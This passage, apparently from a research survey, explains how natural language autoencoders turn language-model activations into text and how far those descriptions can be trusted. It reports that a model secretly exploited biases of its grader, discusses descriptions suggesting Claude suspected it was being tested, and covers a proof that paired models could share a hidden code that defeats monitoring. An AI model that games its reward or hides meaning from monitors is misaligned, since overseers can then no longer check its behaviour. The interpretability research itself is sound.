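Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers began with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read thousands of text fragments and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the two together by repeating three steps:

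1. The verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds each activation from its description, and training adjusts it to reduce the error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, with a penalty for straying from the style of the warm start.

The final fraction of variance explained (FVE) was between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers didn't have to label the activations or choose a property to look for, which helped when they didn't know what to ask. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

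### Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

Good reconstruction shows that the verbalizer and the reconstructor share a code. The code need not be English, even if it consists of English words. Suppose that a second pair of models uses "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs:

| | Ordinary pair | Swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for a cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Verbalizer's description | "cat" | "dog" |
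| Reconstructed activation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| What an English speaker would conclude | cat | dog (wrong) |

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved this for any one-to-one relabelling σ of the possible texts. If AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, relabelling the descriptions and undoing the change before reconstruction gives

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

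Every reconstruction score therefore stays the same, so no score, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what they usually do.

The warm start and the penalty tie the code to English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. To look for hidden codes in the finished autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. It would have fallen much more if the code had relied on exact wording, although a code that consistently swapped two words might survive paraphrasing.

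Denamganaï looked for private conventions by giving one pair's descriptions to a reconstructor from another model family. With descriptions from a Qwen model, the outside reconstructor distinguished true accounts of a conversation from false ones at least as well as Qwen's own did. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the outside one in one version of the test but worse in another that used paraphrased true accounts. The Gemma pair may therefore have some conventions of its own.

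### Invented details

A sentence can also be false even when its words have their ordinary meanings. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models. They gave a language model only an autoencoder's description and asked it to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. They also had it check each claim in the description against the text before the continuation.

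| Model described | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The results in the first column would be impossible if the words had lost their usual meanings. The second column shows how unreliable the individual claims are. For a text about a musician whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames resemble the real one, so they may help the reconstructor even though they are wrong. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the activation, because a model can represent things the text doesn't mention. Lek and colleagues did not test for this.

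When they trained three autoencoders themselves, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and writing defects as reconstruction improved, but also more useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes, which are right more often than the details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that a language model could verify. Using this reward in a short final phase of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague.

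Denamganaï measured how much the descriptions help a reader tell whether a specific account of a conversation is true. A language model had to pick the true account from a list where every other account had one or two altered claims. It scored 0.615 with the description of a Qwen activation and 0.563 with the description for a different conversation. The difference is 12% of the possible improvement. It was about 25% for Gemma, and between 92% and 100% when the model received the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for recognising which conversation an account came from.

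This would be expected if reconstruction only requires a description to identify an activation, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description with two parts, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because altering the state should have different effects depending on which is true.

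Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run interventions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to suggest "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the instructions rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than a random change. Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the output, but object that the second experiment doesn't show whether the state is a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or a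 tendency to give a certain answer, since the change could affect all three in the same way.

The same objection applies to descriptions suggesting that Claude suspected it was being tested. These were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when researchers made the tests more realistic, even when Claude wrote nothing about being tested. But this pattern would also appear if the activations encoded only how artificial a prompt looked.

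### Where a description comes from

A decoder is a language model, so it can answer many questions after learning only the text's topic from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined a standard test with questions such as which currency a country uses. A decoder trained on LatentQA answered 64% of them correctly from Llama 3's activations. Llama 3 also scored 64% when given only the text and the question. In another experiment, one model reconstructed the text from the activations and a second model answered from the reconstructed text. This method matched the decoder on several kinds of question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

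Li and colleagues therefore trained a model on biographies of invented people, which the decoders had never encountered. When the people's attributes were also invented, the decoders got every question wrong, although the model had learned the answers. In another version, the attributes were real but shuffled, so a person's name no longer gave a clue to their country or favourite food. The decoders' answers then matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model had learned.

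Finally, the researchers reversed the setup and trained the decoder, but not the model it was describing, on the biographies. The LatentQA decoder still gave answers that matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

The secret-word results show that a decoder can sometimes do more than this, and Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles also recovered biographical facts added by fine-tuning. The oracles' more varied training may explain part of the difference. One of the most impressive tests of natural language autoencoders is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model had learned from fabricated documents about the biases of the system that graded it, and was secretly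 exploiting those biases. Agents with an autoencoder could discover the cause without access to the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned from the documents too. The result is useful for an audit, but it leaves open how much of the answer came from the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information that the model fails to report from the text. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The text did contain this information, since Claude Opus 4.8 could extract it from the text much more accurately.

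### Comparison with an ordinary probe

Suppose a decoder receives an activation for "The boy that holds the keys" and correctly writes that the subject is singular. If neither chance nor information already in the decoder explains the answer, the activation contained information about the subject's number. There was little reason to doubt this, because the activation at the last token determines the entire prompt.

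The sentence also shows that a reader could extract the information, but this reader is a language model with billions of weights. It may have recovered the words "boy" and "keys" and worked out the grammar itself, which Goedecke warned a large probe might do. The closest equivalents of control tasks are giving the decoder the text alone or the activation from a different text. A predictive concept decoder restricts the decoder's input without limiting how much it can compute.

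A description of a model's activations can also omit information that a simple probe finds. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to see whether the hint changed their answers. A linear probe on the activations could distinguish the cases where the hint changed the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

As with a probe, researchers need to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses the information. An autoencoder makes these interventions easier to set up, because a researcher can edit a sentence instead of looking for a direction in activation space.

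A decoder helps researchers work out what an activation represents mainly by suggesting categories they hadn't considered, just as those studying Othello hadn't at first considered "mine" and "yours". But suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" when the raccoon comes to the cat flap. Read as English, the sentence is false of the raccoon, but we can't tell from that whether the activation stood for "cat" and was wrong, or stood for "cat or raccoon" and the verbalizer translated it badly.
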